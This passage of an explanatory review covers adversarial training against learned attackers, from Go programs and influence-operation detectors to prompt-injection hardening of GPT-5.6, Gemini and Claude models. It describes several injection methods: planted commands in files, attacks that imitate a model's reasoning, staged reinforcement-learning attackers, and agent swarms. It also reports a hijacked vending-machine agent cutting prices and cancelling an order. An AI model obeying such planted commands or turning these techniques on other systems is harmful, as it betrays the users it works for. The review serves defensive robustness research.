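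| Defence | New attacker | Program's search per move | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023) | New, non-cyclic strategy | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
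| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level even with the smallest search in the table. Most of the 467% is compute used to train the original attacker, from which the new one started. The additional training took about 410 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than the 563 used to train the transformer itself.

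Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring-shaped group. The variations are minor to a human player, and an amateur can defend against them almost every time. The program had learned to defend against particular shapes, much as a chatbot can learn to refuse familiar wording. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data in February 2024, and the researchers trained another attacker that successfully used a ring-shaped group against the May version.

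The nine rounds also made the program weaker in ordinary play. When both used the same amount of search, the original KataGo beat the hardened program in 66% of games.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defences makes attacks impossible. Self-play may be part of the reason, since a program that trains only against copies of itself rarely meets the positions these attackers create. They also cite another group's network, which combines the convolutional and transformer designs and was more robust to a set of known cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

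### A detector hardened against varied opponents

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a more successful defence. The policy being hardened is a detector that reads an account's posts one at a time and decides whether to keep watching, flag the account as part of a state-backed influence campaign, or pass it as genuine. The attackers are simulated accounts that choose the emotion, timing and type of each post, while a frozen language model writes the text.

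The researchers first trained agents and detectors against each other in ten separate games. The agents had three different starting points: a copy of real campaign accounts, a version trained to attract engagement, and a version trained to evade another detector. Their goals also differed, and included avoiding detection, attracting engagement, and doing both. One agent didn't adapt. The researchers then ranked the ten agents by how often detectors missed them, and trained a single new detector on all of them, adding the easiest to detect first.

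For the final test, the researchers froze four detectors and trained new agents to evade each one. Each new agent trained for 100 rounds, and they repeated each test with five random seeds. In each cell below, the first figure is the detector's miss rate against an agent from the earlier games, and the second is its miss rate against the new agent.

| Detector's training | Fresh agent starts as a copy of real accounts | Fresh agent starts with engagement training | Fresh agent starts with evasion training |
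|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| One game, against an agent with evasion training | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| All ten agents, in random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| All ten agents, easiest first | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The worst miss rate was 81% for the detector trained only on archived campaigns and 23% for the one trained on all ten agents, easiest first. The second detector also wrongly flagged fewer genuine accounts (10%, compared with 12% for the first), so its lower miss rate didn't come from flagging more people.

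The detector trained in a single game was hardened against a much narrower range of attackers. It missed 31% of new agents that started like its training opponent, but 64% of those that started as copies of real accounts. Co-training alone was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the variety of opponents. Their order also helped, since training against the same ten agents in random order gave a worst miss rate of 37%.

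The test is weaker than a real attack in some respects. The fresh agents began from the same three starting points as the training agents and could vary only emotion, timing and type of post. A real operator could use tactics that the simulation doesn't allow, such as buying old accounts with a genuine history. The budget of 100 rounds was also fairly small, and a longer attack might have done better.

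In a separate test on real campaigns by states absent from the training data, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained on archives alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. But IOHunter, an existing detector that uses connections between accounts and had no adversarial training, scored 0.79. Tian and Rizoiu didn't train fresh agents against IOHunter, so its resistance to an attacker that adapts to it is unknown.

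### What a successful attack proves

A single success by a fresh attacker can refute a claim of robustness at that attacker's budget. *AutoDojo* reports results without repeated runs, arguing that one success already shows what a realistic attacker can do. But the system may still have hardened, because the same attack might have needed a much smaller budget before the training.

The computing power needed to train a successful attacker captures this difference. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Nobody can measure this minimum directly. Each successful attacker shows only that the minimum is no higher than the computing power used to train it, and an attacker that needs less may exist.

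Their results allow a rough comparison at 4,096 search steps per move. The GPU-days include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Program | Attacker's cost in GPU-days | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 2,223 | 97% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | 3,671 | 75% |
| Nine rounds | 7,337 | 59% |

By this measure both defences hardened the program, since the known attacks took 1.7 and 3.3 times as much compute and won less often. But KataGo's total training compute rose from about 21,700 to 41,500 GPU-days between the first two versions, so the attacker's compute fell slightly as a share of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%.

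The same experiment shows that a failed attack doesn't prove a program is robust. At 4,096 search steps, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games against the program from the nine rounds, and further training had stopped helping. The ninth attacker in the series won 59% of its games at the same setting. It had used about five times as much training compute, and it had learned from earlier versions of the program that an outsider might never see.

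The computing power used to train a new attacker also measures only how hard an attack is to find. A human expert studied several of the new attackers and then beat the hardened programs by hand, so later attackers could copy the strategy with very little effort. In the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. A developer who notices an attack quickly and can update the system is therefore in a much better position than one who can't. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but their nine rounds were too few.

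The value of making an attack more expensive depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If hardening raised the cost of breaking a chatbot from $1,000 to $10,000, it would probably stop a fraudster who expects to make $5,000, but it would hardly matter to a government that wants a weapon design and might need only one success.

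## Adversarial training of production models

OpenAI has made the largest published attempt to harden a commercial model by training an attacker. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described how they trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the cheapest.

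### Prompt injection and access to the defender

A language model reads its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or file it opens as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this with a command that the model should ignore. In a direct injection, the user writes a command to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, an outsider hides the command in something that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. If the medical chatbot could open letters that patients upload, one letter might contain a command to send the patient's records to an outside address. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a file or web page.

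A round of GPT-Red's training has five steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red typically reads the user's latest message and the original content of that place, often the result of a single tool call. It may change only that content.
3. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
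4. It submits a final attack, which earns nothing if a real outsider couldn't have made the same change.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Both models then update.

The queries in step 3 make the attacker much stronger. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack after each response worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when there were many attempts. GPT-Red also learned to use queries to search systematically. In one exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range. Halving the range each time takes at most 14 queries, whereas guessing one PIN at a time takes about 5,000 on average.

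GPT-Red also successfully attacked a system that was not part of its training, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

### Why OpenAI used many defenders

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the academic attackers had. So Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders, including some highly robust to different kinds of attack. Because no single attack worked on all of them, the attacker had to probe each defender for its weaknesses.

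They checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders and replaying the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. For the finished GPT-Red, though, the evidence that its attacks vary comes mostly from reading them.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to attacks it has not seen. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, cite an experiment that added attacks from an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to a model's adversarial training. The added attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

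### Frozen attackers and self-play

Wallace and colleagues also tested, in a smaller experiment, whether the attacker has to learn. They trained a small GPT-5 model to resist direct injections from three kinds of attacker: a frozen model with instructions to attack, the same kind of model with query access to the defender, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

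The attacker and defender also didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including old ones. An attacker that trained alone did well against its own target but worse against others.

The robustness measure probably favoured self-play. It averaged OpenAI's benchmarks for direct injection, most of which consist of attacks produced by trained attackers. A defender trained against such an attacker would have an advantage on these benchmarks even if it were no better at resisting attacks by people.

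GPT-5.6 took no part in self-play. GPT-Red finished its training first and then generated attacks for GPT-5.6 to train on, so GPT-5.6 trained against a frozen critic. The small experiment doesn't show how much freezing the critic matters here, because its frozen attackers had not been trained to attack, whereas GPT-Red had learned from many defenders.

### GPT-5.6's results, from familiar attacks to unfamiliar ones

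The table orders the tests roughly by how much they differ from GPT-5.6's training.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | The individual attacks, though probably not the technique | Resisted 95.9% |
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | These attacks, since training used the weaker half | Resisted more than 50% |
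| One dataset held out from each domain | The tasks and scenarios | Resisted more than 50% |
| Agentic coding | The whole domain | Resisted more than 50% |
| New red-teaming exercise by GPT-Red | The attacks and the scenarios, which mirror a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | The attackers as well | None succeeded |

The largest improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. The attacker writes a command in the style of the private notes that a model makes before it answers, and the model treats the command as its own conclusion. GPT-5.1, which had no training against strong automated attackers, resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, a difference too large to be noise. But the attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in this technique, and OpenAI had been training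 its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for several releases. The result shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist a known technique, and provides little evidence about its resistance to techniques that GPT-Red never found.

In tests with held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, so some still worked in every test. It did better against people's attacks than against GPT-Red's, even though people's attacks were further from its training. This is probably because the tests closest to training used attacks that Wallace and colleagues had chosen for having already succeeded, which made those tests the hardest. The results therefore don't show how distance from training alone affects robustness.

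In the new red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, so this was an adaptive test. GPT-Red had earlier found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of similar scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The figure below 4% for GPT-5.6 isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender. An attacker that succeeds on its 25th query has a success rate of 4%, although it has achieved its goal. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with 30 attempts would succeed in about 71% of scenarios. If the successes came from a few weak scenarios, the share would be far lower, and the average doesn't show which was the case.

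GPT-5.6 had a perfect score against human attacks. One attack appeared to succeed, but a person who checked it found a grading error. The competitors had written their attacks for earlier models and couldn't see how GPT-5.6 responded, so the score is evidence only of robustness to a fixed attack distribution.

GPT-5.6 doesn't seem to have achieved these results by refusing more requests. Wallace and colleagues report that its ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that they tested for refusals of legitimate requests.

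The reported tests include no attacker that had trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. It could try out ideas on GPT-5.6, but its weights reflected what had worked on the earlier models. The hardened Go programs also did well against attackers from before the hardening, but then lost to new ones.

### An outside team trains its own attacker

In September 2026, researchers at Penn State and Purdue ran the missing test on the two smaller GPT-5.6 models (Yin, Jin and colleagues, *Climbing the Hill*, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write indirect injections. They trained it on coding tasks from AgentDyn, a public benchmark, and tested it on all 560 of the benchmark's cases, which also cover shopping and daily life.

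Training directly against either GPT-5.6 model failed completely, and the attacker's success rate stayed at 0%. As in GRPO, the attacker makes K attempts at each case and learns only when their rewards differ. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attacks per group and a success rate of one in 10,000, the attacker can learn from only about one group in 1,250. At a success rate of 5%, it can learn from about one group in three.

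Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker in stages, first against GPT-5-nano, which it could already beat sometimes, then against Luna, and then against Terra. The choice of stages mattered. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-nano as the first target, the attacker succeeded in only 1.4% of cases against Luna, even with ten attempts per case. Without the Luna stage, it succeeded in only 1.6% of cases against Terra.

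The table compares the attacker from the full sequence with OpenAI's own tests on known attacks.

| Model | Known attacks resisted, connected apps | Known attacks resisted, search and function calls | Success of attacker trained directly | Success of attacker trained in stages, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% | 0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% | 0% | 45.0% |

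A developer who stopped at either of the first two kinds of test would have thought Luna very robust, and the failed training runs would have seemed to confirm it. The results on Luna support the warning in *RAISED* (2026) that a failed run is not evidence of robustness. That paper, which proposes a defence for AI agents, reports a similar failure with the same attack method.

These results show that Luna and Terra are not robust to a learning attacker with a modest budget, but they don't show that GPT-Red's training achieved nothing. Simple attacks had stopped working, and Yin and colleagues needed several stages to find an attack that worked. Measuring the improvement would require repeating the attacker's training sequence against GPT-5.5 or, better, against a version of GPT-5.6 without the adversarial training.

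The sequence of training ended with Terra, so these results do not show how robust Sol is to a trained attacker. Yin and colleagues did show that further training can substantially improve an attacker that already has some success against a new model. The attacker trained against Terra succeeded in 35.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which it had never trained on, and in 82.3% after further training against that model. It then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, without any more training, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to prompt injection.

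The attacker also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a successor to the GPT-5.6 models, while the benchmark's standard attack and the untrained attacker never succeeded. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship successor, resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, and it also reports new tests with its latest internal attackers. These are OpenAI's own tests, and they concern a different kind of attack.

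The two sets of GPT-5.6 results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's headline figures are for Sol at high reasoning effort, while Yin and colleagues ran their main tests on the smaller models at medium effort. OpenAI also averages over attempts, whereas Yin and colleagues got 93.8% and 45.0% by counting a case as broken if any of ten attempts worked. With a single attempt, the rates were 69.6% for Luna and 18.3% for Terra, still far above 4%.

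### Google's and Anthropic's results

Google began reporting similar training a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that continually attacks Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, the company fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on those attacks so that the model would ignore planted commands and carry out the user's request. Adaptive attacks had raised the attack success rate against the defences of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, in 16 of 24 cases.

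*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most informative results on Gemini. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that search for a working injection together, comparing results and sharing notes. The agents' weights don't change, but they adapt their attack to the defender over as many as 320 queries. Each of the 100 scenarios gives the attacker a harmless goal unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure when the user has asked to book a tutor. The defender therefore can't succeed just by recognising that an action is dangerous.

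The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each Gemini model resisted the first 150 queries.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, appeared fully robust until it was attacked by agents running on Argon itself, which lowered its resistance to 66% when given the full 320 queries. Human-written attacks would not have revealed this weakness, since recent Gemini models fail on less than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition. Any released model can also become less resistant as attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same weights in every test, but its resistance fell from 73% to 34% when a better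 attacker became available.

Kurakin and colleagues, who work for Google DeepMind, switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so the figures are for the model alone. The figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Argon is also a more capable model than the Flash versions.

Damianakis and Psounis write that Anthropic trained early versions of a Claude model to recognise commands injected into the results of tool calls. Those versions became more likely to obey commands hidden in text that the user had pasted into the conversation. The training seems to have taught a rule about where commands appear, because a model that had learned to distrust planted commands in general would have resisted both kinds.

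The blog SuperAlign gives second-hand figures for Claude Opus 4.6, taken from Anthropic's own evaluations. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 90% after about 12 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Additional safeguards lowered the rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. A single robustness figure for this model would be close to meaningless, because the success rate depends so much on the task and the number of attempts.

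### What production results leave out

No developer has published results for a copy of a production model that differs only in lacking the adversarial training. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, any of which might affect its resistance to attack. Robustness also doesn't always improve with each release or with a model's general ability. On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-nano. Yin and colleagues, however, chose GPT-5-nano as an easy first target.

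Jailbreak results are a rough substitute for the missing control model, because GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. According to OpenAI, Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 does, but it scored 91.0% on known injections through search and function calls, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4. (OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.5 on that test.) If GPT-5.6 had become more robust just by becoming more capable, its resistance to jailbreaks should probably have improved too. This suggests that training on injections caused much of the gain, and that the gain didn't carry over to other attacks. The evidence is weak because the two tests differ in difficulty and OpenAI describes its jailbreak results as directional.

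Developers also change several defences at once. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the activations of Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer. For Astra, OpenAI says it invested further in training the model itself. OpenAI left system-level defences out of GPT-Red's new exercise, so the figure below 4% can't be due to them. But outside researchers test the models through public interfaces and may face some of these defences without knowing it. If an attack fails, they can't tell whether the model resisted it or something else blocked it.

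The same model name can refer to different versions, so a test of a model in one product isn't necessarily a test of the model in another. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

The hardest problem is that developers can count only the failures that someone finds. Suppose a model has 100 exploitable weaknesses, and an attacker finds 60 of them, which training then removes. The attacker's success rate drops to zero, and 40 weaknesses remain. Damianakis and Psounis express the problem in terms of attack techniques. Let C be the set of all classes of technique, S the classes that a test covers, and R_c the share of scenarios in which the model survives the best attack of class c. Then

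min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c

The test therefore overstates the model's worst-case robustness unless it includes the weakest class, which an adaptive attacker doesn't necessarily find by itself. In figures from Google that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't use it enough.

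User reports won't fill the gap. A successful injection can make an agent leak a file and still give the user a normal-looking answer, so the user may never know about the leak.
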